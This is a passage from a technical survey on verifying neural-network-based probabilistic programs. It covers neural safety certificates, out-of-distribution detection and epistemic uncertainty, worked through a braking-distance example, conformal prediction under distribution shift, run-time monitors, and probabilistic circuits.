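Some systems have no useful certificate of this kind. If gusts of wind are normally distributed, a car that corrects its position after every gust will still eventually meet one big enough to push it out of its lane. The probability of ever leaving the lane is therefore 1, so no valid V can start below 1. A common variation lets V rise by up to c per step on average, and the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most V(start) + c·n. If each step has at most a 0.001 chance of taking the car out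 of its lane, then setting V to 0 inside the lane and 1 outside it works with c = 0.001. The probability of leaving the lane within 50 steps is then at most 5%.

### Training a network to find the certificate

Guessing V is easy for a simple walk but not for most programs. Older methods search for linear functions or polynomials. Abate and colleagues train a neural network to be V, in a loop:

1. Train the network on sampled states. The training penalises values below 1 in unsafe states, average increases elsewhere, and a high value at the start.
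2. Ask a solver to look for any state, sampled or not, that violates the conditions.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate.

The network's output is a sum of ReLUs, so it can't be negative. The solver, Z3, checks whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The network doesn't have to be trusted, because a badly trained one fails the check. Its role is similar to that of a guide that only proposes values for importance weighting, except that here the check produces a proof.

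Abate and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of 17 small programs, which model robots near hazards or loops running on unreliable hardware, and compared it with an exact search for the best linear certificate. Four programs had no linear certificate, but the neural method proved limits of about 0.12 or lower for all of them. It also gave clearly better limits on six others, lowering the limit on a robot's chance of falling off a cliff from 0.45 to 0.06. On the seven simplest programs its limits were slightly worse, for example 0.017 against 0.012. The linear search never took more than 0.4 seconds, while the neural method took between about 6 seconds and 4 minutes. The neural method succeeded at least 8 times in 10 on all but one program, where one of its two training methods never worked because the average it had to differentiate wasn't smooth.

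Even the better limits can be extremely loose. In one program, a robot starts at 10 and moves up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability. The program stops if the position falls below 0, and a position above 100 is a hazard. The best linear certificate proves a limit of 0.099 on the probability of reaching the hazard, and the networks lowered this to 0.027. But V(x) = 1.618^(x − 101) also meets all the conditions, because (1.618 + 1/1.618²)/2 = 1, and it proves a limit of about 10⁻¹⁹. A sum of three ReLUs has only a few straight pieces, so it can't follow an exponential curve over such a long range. The difference between 0.027 and 10⁻¹⁹ could decide whether a safety argument succeeds.

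None of the 17 programs contains a network. The solver also needs a formula for the average of V after one step, and a neural transition would make that formula much larger.

### How large the state can be

The tests that apply bounds over several steps all have small states:

| Method | Work | Transition | State dimensions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cells | Adams and colleagues (2022) | networks with 5 layers of 100 neurons | 5 | no fixed limit |
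| Cells, random weights | Wicker and colleagues (2023) | Bayesian network with 50 neurons | 4 | 50 |
| Mixtures, total variation | Figueiredo and colleagues | hand-written car model | 3 | 5 |
| Mixtures, Wasserstein | Adams and colleagues (2025) | pendulum network with 2 layers of 64 neurons | 2 | 20 |
| Mixtures, Wasserstein | Adams and colleagues (2025) | hand-written model of four water tanks | 4 | 20 |

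The five-dimensional case took about two hours on a laptop processor, and the four-dimensional Bayesian one took six hours on 90 processor cores. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) includes tests on a non-linear system in ten dimensions. Its method replaces each distribution with a finite set of weighted points. Adams and colleagues object that this kind of approximation requires combining every point for the state with every point for the noise, which limits how far it can scale.

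In their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues also analysed a simulated car with 25 dimensions, but they covered a single step and checked only whether the next action moves the car away from its goal. They did not divide dimensions that don't affect safety, such as the direction of the main sensor.

The number of cells is the main obstacle to larger states because it grows exponentially with the dimension, as does the number of latent boxes. Spread evenly over five dimensions, even 15,000 cells give only about seven per dimension. Abate (2025) argues in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that certificates could reduce this problem because they don't require a finite model of the state space. The difficulty is then finding and checking the certificate function. No certificate in the experiments on the 17 programs had more than four neurons in its hidden layers,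 and Abate and colleagues leave open how well the approach scales to deeper networks.

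## Does the program know when it has left its training data?

Suppose the engineers trained the braking program's network on test drives from one mild winter, and no drive had a slipperiness z above 1. On real roads, the stopping distance is 1 + 2z for all positive z. The network is right up to z = 1, but above that its predicted distance rises at only half the true rate, because there were no training data in that range to prevent this.

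The real stopping distance then exceeds 4 when z exceeds 1.5, not 2. If the prior for z is correct, perhaps because it comes from decades of weather records, the hazard has a probability of 0.067. A verifier would still certify 0.023, which is correct for the model but not for the real road. More test drives in mild weather wouldn't expose the error, because the network fits them perfectly.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

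*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or imperfect learning. In the braking program, the sensor's noise is aleatoric. The uncertainty about the slope beyond z = 1 is epistemic, and a few drives on ice would resolve it.

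The original program has no epistemic uncertainty, because all its weights are fixed numbers. One way to add some is to make the weight of the second ReLU random:

```
w ~ Normal(0, 1)                     # unknown weight, drawn once
z ~ Normal(0, 1)                     # drawn afresh for each road
d = 1 + 2*ReLU(z) + w*ReLU(z - 1)
y ~ Normal(d, 0.5)
```

Setting w to −1 gives back the original network, and setting it to 0 gives the real road. For a known z, the variance of the sensor reading splits into two parts:

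Var(y | z) = E[ Var(y | z, w) ] + Var( E[y | z, w] )

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the variance that would remain if we knew w, averaged over w. It always equals 0.25. The second term, the epistemic part, is the variance in the predictions across different weights. It is zero up to z = 1 and (z − 1)² after that. At z = 0.5, all of the variance is sensor noise. At z = 2 the epistemic part is 1, four times the noise variance, and at z = 3 it is 4.

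This version of the program does signal that it has left its training region, but the size of the signal depends entirely on the prior the engineer chose for w. In every mild-winter drive the second ReLU outputs zero, so w has no effect on the data and its posterior equals its prior, however many drives there are. With the prior above, the hazard averages 0.060, close to the true value. With a prior of Normal(−1, 0.1), the average would be 0.023 again, with very little epistemic variance.

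A Bayesian neural network treats all its weights the way this program treats w. Ensembles and Gaussian processes are two other common representations. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and the disagreement among their predictions represents the epistemic uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions for which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. As a layer in a program, it can have low variance near the data and higher variance further away, at a rate that depends on the covariance formula the programmer picks.

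Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to represent epistemic uncertainty about its different parts, and warn that many machine learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in novel situations. They write that Bayesian inference over world models solves this problem in theory, although exact inference is usually intractable. But beyond the data, inference returns the prior, as it does for the weight w, so it helps only if the prior gives reasonable probability to what happens there.

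### How ReLU networks extrapolate

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on a range of functions. Outside the training range, the predictions along any direction from the origin quickly became close to linear, and a linear fit explained more than 99% of their variation. The paper also proves that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance from the origin.

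These networks therefore get most curved functions wrong outside the training data. But the paper proves that a very wide network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough training data covering every direction. In experiments, the error was much larger when the data covered only some directions.

The real road in our example is straight on each side of z = 0, so a trained network might well continue it correctly. Real stopping distances are harder to extrapolate because they are inversely proportional to grip. From 20 metres per second, a car needs about 41 metres to stop when the friction coefficient is 0.5, and 204 metres when it is 0.1. A network that learned the curve down to 0.5 and then continued in a straight line would predict 73 metres at 0.1.

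### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

The members of an ensemble tend to extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five networks trained on the mild-winter data continue beyond z = 1 with slopes between 1.9 and 2.1. The resulting hazard estimates range from 0.063 to 0.070, so they look precise. But if black ice forms at z = 1.2 and every stop on it takes more than 4 units, the true hazard is 0.115. Disagreement among the networks measures only how much the training runs differ, so it can't be used to detect an error they share.

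An uncertainty score can fail to detect a change in physics, as it did in a test with a simulated car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes UNISafe, which uses an ensemble to measure a learned world model's uncertainty, treats highly uncertain states as unsafe, and overrides actions that lead to them. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score barely changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the whole map, scores were similar inside and outside the zone, probably because the positions and actions all resembled the training data and only the physics had changed.

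Berger and colleagues found a different failure in world models of the same family, which predict a compressed code for each camera image instead of the physical state. They trained five extra networks to predict the next code and used the disagreement among them as the measure of uncertainty. This worked for a single step. In simulations of up to 50 steps that began in unfamiliar states, the predicted codes drifted back towards familiar ones, so the disagreement shrank while the prediction error stayed large. A comparable model of physical states became unstable instead, and its uncertainty rose along with its error. Berger and colleagues describe their plots of this drift as observations rather than definitive findings. If the drift is general, though, a long simulation can look more reliable as its predictions get further from the truth.

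Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, and tested three warning signals:

- how much a predicted code changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again;
- how much the prediction still moves during the last steps of its calculation;
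- how much predictions from different random seeds differ.

On 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signals rose with the error, and errors were concentrated where training data were sparse. The sequences came from the training tasks, so this result mainly concerns sparsely covered parts of familiar environments. It doesn't contradict the result from the slippery zone, where the data were plentiful but out of date. Adapting the model to a new environment took only 50 real runs.

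### Benchmarks for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test such signals by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The standard score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is assigned higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

*probly* (2026) reports that ensembles and a method that outputs sets of probability distributions both clearly beat a single network on a benchmark built around ImageNet photographs. Evidential networks, which directly estimate their own uncertainty, were among the worst. But ensembles can still make many errors. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), an ensemble of five networks trained on intensive-care records scored 0.75 at recognising newborns' records as unfamiliar. This means that when a newborn's record was paired with a familiar one, the ensemble ranked the two the wrong way round about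 a quarter of the time.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that no refinement will fix this. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, and an input from another distribution can fit one of those labels very well. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs will have little uncertainty about a photograph of an unknown animal that looks like a cat. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) largely agrees but found that part of the poor record comes from flawed benchmarks. One benchmark's "unfamiliar" set contained a class on which the network had been trained, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

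A detector can do better if it also trains on labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), this requires complete, relevant and accurately labelled data. That requirement is hard to meet in a safety argument, because the inputs that matter most may be ones nobody has imagined.

### Likelihood doesn't measure familiarity

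A generative model assigns a probability density to every input, so rejecting inputs with a low density seems to be a more direct test. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a flow, an invertible network whose density has an exact formula, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When they then gave it photographs of house numbers, it did not assign them the low densities that the test relies on.

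The paper reports densities in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density around 2^3,300 times higher than that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. Variational autoencoders and models that predict an image pixel by pixel showed the same effect. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 photographs.

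The model's density is exact here, so inaccurate inference isn't the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) says the problem is worst when the new data are "simpler" than the training data. Probabilistic circuits, another kind of learned model, also compute exact densities, but that alone doesn't protect them from the problem.

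High-dimensional distributions help explain this. If we draw 3,072 standard normal numbers, the density is highest when all of them are zero, but the length of the resulting vector is nearly always close to 55. Nearly all draws fall in a region called the typical set, which doesn't include the point of highest density.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test that rejects inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. The test caught several of the hard cases from the earlier paper, but it still accepts unfamiliar inputs whose density is ordinary.

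### When better inference makes predictions worse

Most of the evidence that Bayesian neural networks do well on unfamiliar data comes from rough approximations to the posterior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is far more accurate but takes hours on several processors even for small networks. The Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

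The explanation is the same as for the weight w. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero). A weight on a corner pixel therefore has no effect on any training image, so its posterior equals its prior, and each network drawn from the posterior has random weights there. When noise brightens the corners of a test image, these weights pass the noise to the next layer. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes unused ones to zero, so the network ignores the corners. The paper shows that any linear dependence among the inputs causes the same problem, and pixels that are always zero are the simplest case.

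Accurate inference made the best guess about a corrupted image worse. Lower certainty alone would have been reasonable. Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data never vary. This assumption is sensible for camera noise, but in the braking program it would force w towards zero and remove the warning about icy roads.

A separate line of work asks what happens very far from the data. An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes almost completely certain there, because its output is linear and grows without limit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two-class problems that normally distributed weights prevent this, even if only the last layer has them. At a distance δ from the data, suppose the network's output has mean 2δ and standard deviation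 δ. A standard approximation then gives a confidence of

σ( 2δ / √(1 + (π/8)·δ²) )

where σ is the sigmoid function. As δ grows, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and the confidence approaches 96%, whereas an ordinary network's would approach 100%. A standard deviation of 2δ would bring the limit down to 83%.

So the remedy is partial, because a classifier that is 96% sure about something it has never seen is still overconfident. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced this to the variance growing only with the square of the distance, as it does for w. They added a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLUs, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. Far from the data, the predicted probabilities then approach an even split between the classes. The addition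 works on a network that is already trained, and its variance is negligible near the data by design. The theorem covers only the limit far from the data, so it does not apply to a car that drives from mild roads onto slightly icy ones.

### Why data alone can't settle it

These failures have specific causes, and better methods may remove some of them. There is also an obstacle that no method can remove. Consider three worlds that are identical up to z = 1:

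- the stopping distance bends at z = 1, as the network does, and the hazard is 0.023;
- the distance continues as 1 + 2z, and the hazard is 0.067;
- black ice covers every road beyond z = 1, every stop there takes more than 4, and the hazard is 0.159.

Test drives with z at most 1 have exactly the same distribution in all three worlds, so a procedure that receives only those drives behaves the same way in each. If it reports an upper limit that has to be valid in every world, the limit must be at least 0.159, the whole probability of leaving the training region. A limit with 95% confidence must be at least 0.159 in at least 95% of datasets, even if the first world is the real one. Guaranteeing a smaller limit requires an assumption about drives with z above 1.

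Even 0.159 depends on the weather records behind the prior for z. If the prior also came from the mild winter, the data would set no limit on how often icy roads occur.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a similar limit, a "no free lunch" theorem, for recognising unfamiliar inputs. The theorem assumes that we can divide the input space into as many separate regions as we like, and that nearly all the familiar data could lie in any group of regions and nearly all the unfamiliar data in any other. Under these assumptions, no detector can have a uniform guarantee, meaning one sample size that is enough in every case. A finite sample leaves many regions empty, and the detector can't determine from the sample which of them belong to the familiar data. Real data are usually more orderly than this, but that is again an assumption.

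### What an assumption buys

Suppose an engineer accepts that the stopping distance never jumps and grows by at most 2 for each unit of z. It is 3 at z = 1, so beyond that point

d ≤ 3 + 2(z − 1) = 1 + 2z

and the hazard requires z above 1.5. The bound is 0.067, which holds on the real road and happens to equal the true value. Other assumptions give other bounds:

| Assumption about roads beyond z = 1 | Upper bound on the hazard |
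|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| No jumps, slope at most 4 | 0.106 |
| No jumps, slope at most 3 | 0.091 |
| No jumps, slope at most 2 | 0.067 |
| No jumps, slope at most 1 | 0.023 |

Limits on higher derivatives can give a lower bound as well. Suppose the drives show that the slope is 2 as z approaches 1, and the engineer assumes it changes by at most 1 per unit of z. The hazard then lies between 0.056 and 0.074. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) develops statistical methods that use bounded derivatives to limit a function outside the region with data.

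A verifier can't check these assumptions, because they are about the road rather than the network. It can prove that the network's slope never exceeds 2, but that doesn't limit how sharply the road's behavior changes. The braking program's network has a slope of 1 beyond z = 1, which implies nothing about ice. The limit has to come from physics, from experience with similar cars, or from a belief that the slopes in the data are representative. Black ice that begins at a particular z violates the assumption in every row of the table except the first.

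### What conformal prediction assumes

Conformal prediction, the method behind the coverage guarantees for amortised guides, works with any network, but its guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes this as a mild condition. That is true when new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, but the condition is violated when, for example, a network calibrated during a mild winter is then used on icy roads.

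With 999 mild-winter drives, the 950th smallest error would be about 0.98, so the 95% interval would be the network's prediction plus or minus 0.98. At z = 2 the network predicts 4, but the readings centre on 5, and the interval contains only 48% of them. At z = 3 it contains 2% of the readings. Across all roads, the intervals still contain 92% of readings, so an overall check would hardly reveal the problem.

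*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out that standard conformal methods treat the model as fixed and may lose their coverage under such shifts. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this loss of coverage on a robot arm. Using a published world model and 192 recorded movements, they shifted the mix from mostly small movements to mostly large ones. The model and the physics stayed the same, but the coverage of the 90% prediction sets fell to 55.0%.

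Reweighting can correct this. Mittal and Gupta trained a simple classifier to tell the old mix from the new one, and used it to estimate how much more common each kind of movement had become. They weighted each calibration case in that proportion, and coverage rose to 90.9%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − TV, where α is the intended error rate (here 10%) and TV is the total variation distance between the estimated mix and the true one (0.9% in this test). However, the 500 weighted cases provided only as much information as about 73 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 raised that number to 125 but cut coverage to 83.8%.

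Mittal and Gupta state that the physics must be the same, that the guarantee covers one step at a time, and that every situation possible in the new mix must also have been possible in the old one. The braking example fails the last condition. No calibration drive has z above 1, so there are no such drives to give more weight to.

### Sets of probabilities instead of averages

If the slope beyond z = 1 is unknown but lies between 0 and 2, a Bayesian engineer might treat every value as equally likely. The average hazard is then 0.026, which is within the program's limit of 0.03. But if the slope is 2, it is 2 on every road in the country, and the hazard is 0.067. The average combines that possibility with others in which the hazard is nearly zero.

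Imprecise probability keeps the range by using a set of distributions. It reports the lowest and highest probabilities that any of them gives to an event, here 0 and 0.067. The program fails because the upper value is above the limit of 0.03. The set contains the same information as the engineer's original statement about the slope, while the average also assumed, without supporting data, that all slopes are equally likely.

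Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models to be nondeterministic, meaning that a model may specify a set of possible behaviours, for example for the people around an AI system. The verifier must check the specification for each behaviour in the set. They suggest nondeterminism as a way to keep models of complex systems interpretable. The interval cells used for learned transitions over many steps are also sets of distributions, but they account for approximation error in the proof, not ignorance about the world.

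The size of the set is difficult to choose. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) includes all distributions within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the learned prediction, and sets that radius by conformal prediction on held-out runs. For example, a radius of 0.029 around the braking program's distribution is enough to include one with a hazard of 0.067. But the held-out runs are familiar, so the radius reflects the model's errors on familiar data. The paper therefore adds a separate threshold for detecting unfamiliar states. This threshold is also set using familiar data. It guarantees that the system will recognise most familiar states as familiar, but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar states the system will miss.

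### What a run-time monitor adds

A monitor checks the system while it operates, and can replace an assumption about the road with one about a sensor. In the braking program, no road with z up to 1 has a stopping distance above 3. Suppose the car slows down whenever the sensor reads more than 3. A hazard then escapes the monitor only if two things happen:

1. z is above 1, which has probability 0.159.
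2. The distance is above 4 but the reading is 3 or less. That is an error of at least two standard deviations, with probability at most 0.023.

The probability of an undetected hazard is therefore at most 0.159 × 0.023, or about 0.0036, whatever the stopping distances are beyond z = 1. The drawback is that the car slows down on about 17% of real roads. The proof also assumes that the sensor is as accurate on ice as elsewhere, which nobody has tested. If ice doubled the noise, the bound would be 0.025. This assumption is easier to check than one about all icy roads, because engineers can test a sensor in a cold chamber at any time of year.

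Cao and Bansal built a monitor on a related principle. At each step, their system compares the world model's prediction with what the cameras show. It draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and acts as if the least safe state in the ball were the real one. When the car sped up in the slippery zone, the error rose immediately and the car steered away from the obstacle. The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the cameras delivered outdated images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best rival method. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in one simulated test with a changed world model, but it often stopped the arm before the task was finished.

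The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which widens the ball after each miss and narrows it otherwise. Without a cap on the radius, the long-run share of misses approaches the chosen rate for any sequence of errors. Cao and Bansal cap the radius, however, and their theorem for the capped version assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. With their settings for the simulated arm, the theorem implies that in a run of 100 steps, with 95% probability, the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of the steps. This bound is too weak to support a claim about collisions, and Cao and Bansal say that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The ball also grows only after a miss, which may be too late for a car that has already skidded on ice.

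## Can a probabilistic circuit replace the network?

The methods so far start with a network whose probabilities are hard to compute, then bound, test or monitor it. A probabilistic circuit is a learned model built only from sums and products, arranged so that one pass through it gives an exact probability. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes circuits as hybrids that represent a full joint distribution, as older probabilistic models do, and need only one or a few passes per answer, as neural networks do. A circuit can replace a network for a modest number of readable variables, but circuits still fit images and text much worse than networks do.

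### Sums and products

A circuit is a graph with three kinds of node. A leaf holds the distribution of one variable. A product node multiplies its children, which treats them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, so it represents a mixture.

Take two yes-or-no variables, I for an icy road and L for a long stop, and a circuit with one sum node over two product nodes:

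| Component | Weight | P(I) | P(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The probability of ice and a long stop together takes one pass:

P(I and L) = 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1715

To get P(L), we set both leaves for I to 1, because the probabilities of ice and no ice add up to 1. The pass then gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.245. Setting the leaves for L to 1 instead gives P(I) = 0.31. The conditional probability P(L | I) is therefore 0.1715 / 0.31 = 0.553.

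Ice more than doubles the chance of a long stop here, although ice and long stops are independent within each component. The dependence comes from the sum node, because learning that the road is icy raises the probability of component A from 0.3 to 0.77.

With two yes-or-no variables, we could have listed all four outcomes. A hundred such variables have about 10³⁰ outcomes, but a pass through a circuit still takes about one operation per connection in the graph.

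### What each property makes exact

Setting a leaf to 1 works only if the graph satisfies two rules about which variables appear below each node. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) defines them as follows.

*Decomposability* means that the children of a product node share no variables. The sum over all outcomes then splits into a separate sum for each child. If a product node multiplied component A's leaf for I by itself, its values would add up to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a pass with the leaves set to 1 would return 1.

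*Smoothness* means that the children of a sum node all have the same variables. Suppose component B had no leaf for L. Summing over both values of L would count B twice, for a total of 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.7, but the pass would again return 1. Adding the missing leaves easily repairs this fault. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) notes that the repair enlarges a circuit only polynomially, whereas decomposability is hard to impose afterwards.

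A third property, *determinism*, means that for any complete outcome, at most one child of each sum node has a nonzero value. The software finds the most probable outcome by replacing each sum with a maximum, which can give the wrong answer without determinism. For example, if one component with weight 0.4 always gives a short stop and two components with weight 0.3 each always give a long stop, taking the maximum selects the short stop, even though the long stop has probability 0.6.

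| Property | Query that becomes exact and fast |
|---|---|
| Smoothness and decomposability | Any marginal or conditional probability |
| The same, plus determinism | The most probable complete outcome |
| The same, plus a stricter determinism for chosen variables | The most probable values of those variables, with the others summed out |
| Structured decomposability | The product of two circuits |

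*Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) points out that the stricter determinism in the third row works for only one choice of variables, so a user with many different questions would need many circuits. Structured decomposability, in the last row, requires all product nodes with the same variables to split them the same way. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) says its main advantage is that it allows circuits to be multiplied, and its disadvantage is that it makes them larger.

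### Compared with other generative models

Most neural generative models make sampling easy but allow few exact queries, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*. In this table, "no" means that there is no efficient exact method in general:

| Model | Density of a complete outcome | Marginals | Conditionals | Probability of a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
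| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound only | No | No | No |
| Flow | Yes | No | No | No |
| Autoregressive model | Yes | Only for the first few variables in its order | Only for later variables given all earlier ones | No |
| Diffusion model | Usually only a bound | No | No | No |
| Smooth, decomposable circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Boxes |

A language model is autoregressive, so it gives the exact probability of the tenth word given the first nine. Computing the probability that the tenth word is "ice" when the first nine are unknown requires a sum over every possible beginning. A probabilistic circuit can compute either probability in one pass.

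A box is a region defined by a range for each variable, such as a speed between 20 and 30 and a temperature below zero. To compute the box's probability, the circuit has each leaf return the probability that its variable falls in its range.

### How circuits grew

Early circuits were irregular graphs with few connections, which graphics processors handle badly. In *Einsum Networks*, Peharz, Lang and colleagues (2020) merged many small sums and products into one large array operation. This reduced time and memory by up to a factor of a hundred and let them train circuits on photographs of house numbers and faces.

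Larger circuits, however, made poor use of their extra components. To address this, latent variable distillation, introduced in 2022, uses a neural model's internal codes to assign each training example to a starting component. Ordinary training continues from there. The finished model is still a plain circuit, so its answers remain exact. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) introduced PyJuice, a system for training and running large circuits efficiently.

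Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, reduced the computation in the sum nodes. For text they used hidden Markov models, circuits in which each letter depends on a hidden state that changes from one letter to the next. With h states, an ordinary sum layer multiplies by a full h × h table of weights, which takes h² operations. A Monarch layer replaces the table with two sparse ones and takes 2h^1.5 operations. The largest Monarch model had 524,288 states, 16 times as many as the largest ordinary model's 32,768, but used about 30% fewer operations per letter.

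Ordinary sum nodes can only add, so a circuit may need a great many components to represent a region of low probability inside a distribution. A squared circuit instead allows negative weights and squares the final output so that it can't be negative. Normalising it means multiplying the circuit by itself, which requires structured decomposability. Some distributions have a small squared circuit but need an exponentially large ordinary one. *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) proves that the reverse also happens, so neither kind is better in general. When Zhang and colleagues reran published squared-circuit code on text8, a plain English dataset, the model needed 3.17 bits per character, compared with 1.69 for an ordinary hidden Markov model.

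### How far behind neural models they are

Zhang and colleagues compare their best circuits with a text diffusion model from 2024 (SEDD), a flow from 2017 (RealNVP) and an image diffusion model from 2021 (VDM). Lower is better throughout:

| Data | Measure | Monarch circuit, 2025 | Neural models |
|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | bits per character | 1.57 | at most 1.47 (SEDD) |
| One Billion Words | perplexity | 190 | at most 40 (SEDD) |
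| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | bits per colour value | 4.62 | 4.28 (RealNVP), 3.72 (VDM) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | bits per colour value | 4.33 | 3.98 (RealNVP), 3.40 (VDM) |

On letters, circuits are close. On whole words they are far behind: a perplexity of 190 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 190 equally likely ones. On images, a circuit from 2025 trails a flow from 2017. The gap to VDM of 0.90 bits per colour value adds up to about 2,800 bits for a 32 × 32 image. (Papers on circuits sometimes report a better figure, such as 4.01 instead of 4.62, for images whose colours they first convert in a way that loses information. Those figures aren't comparable with the neural ones.)

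The best results on images have hardly improved since. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, reached 4.64 on the 32 × 32 images in October 2026. Their circuit scores the four quarters of an image separately, and Zhang and colleagues' circuit does the same with blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. If a pedestrian straddles the line between two blocks, these models treat the left half of the body as independent of the right half. The probability of one half given the other is exact but useless, because it always equals the probability of that half alone.

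### Why larger circuits gain so little

Shao and Liu trained circuits with the same tree of variables but increasing numbers of latent states. Doubling the number of states from 16 to 32 improved the average log-likelihood by 97 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while doubling it from 512 to 1,024 improved the average by 13 nats.

They explain this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one group of variables reveals about another. If two groups interact only through a choice among h components, their mutual information can't exceed log₂ h. The ice circuit has two components, so its limit is 1 bit, and its actual mutual information is 0.16 bits. A circuit with 2,048 states has a limit of 11 bits. Shao and Liu's circuits reached 3.62 bits on average, while a neural estimate for the real images was at least 8.37 bits. Each doubling of the states raised the limit by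 1 bit but the learned mutual information by only 0.23 bits.

So at these sizes, training seems to be at least part of the difficulty. Shao and Liu prove that components that start out identical stay identical throughout standard training. They also found that how sharply the circuit assigns each image to a few states after two passes through the data is an early sign of a good start. But choosing the best start and the best tree in this way improved the full-image score only from 4.648 to 4.637.

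Zhao and colleagues compared circuits with Transformers, the networks behind large language models, and found two structural causes. The first is that a circuit predicts the next token by averaging a fixed set of distributions, one for each latent state. The average can give a token more than half of the probability only if at least one of those distributions does, and each distribution can do that for only one token. Across all contexts, a circuit with 128 states can therefore give more than half of the probability to at most 128 different tokens, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. A Transformer doesn't have this limit because it computes unrestricted scores and then converts them into probabilities.

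Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model a Transformer-style output layer, and it roughly matched a small Transformer on a modest collection of news text, but not on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. However, the new output layer is no longer a sum of products, so the model generally can no longer compute exact marginals.

The second cause is that a Transformer relates different words depending on the text, whereas the circuits in these tests relate words through a tree fixed in advance. On artificial data in which tokens depended on their neighbours, a circuit with a matching tree had a loss of 3.16 per token, close to the Transformer's 3.02. With a tree meant for distant dependencies, the loss was 6.28. Putting circuits with different trees under a single sum node keeps marginals exact but breaks structured decomposability. This reduced the loss on artificial data with both kinds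 of dependence from 6.22 to 5.43, but made no difference on the news text.

### What small circuits can't express

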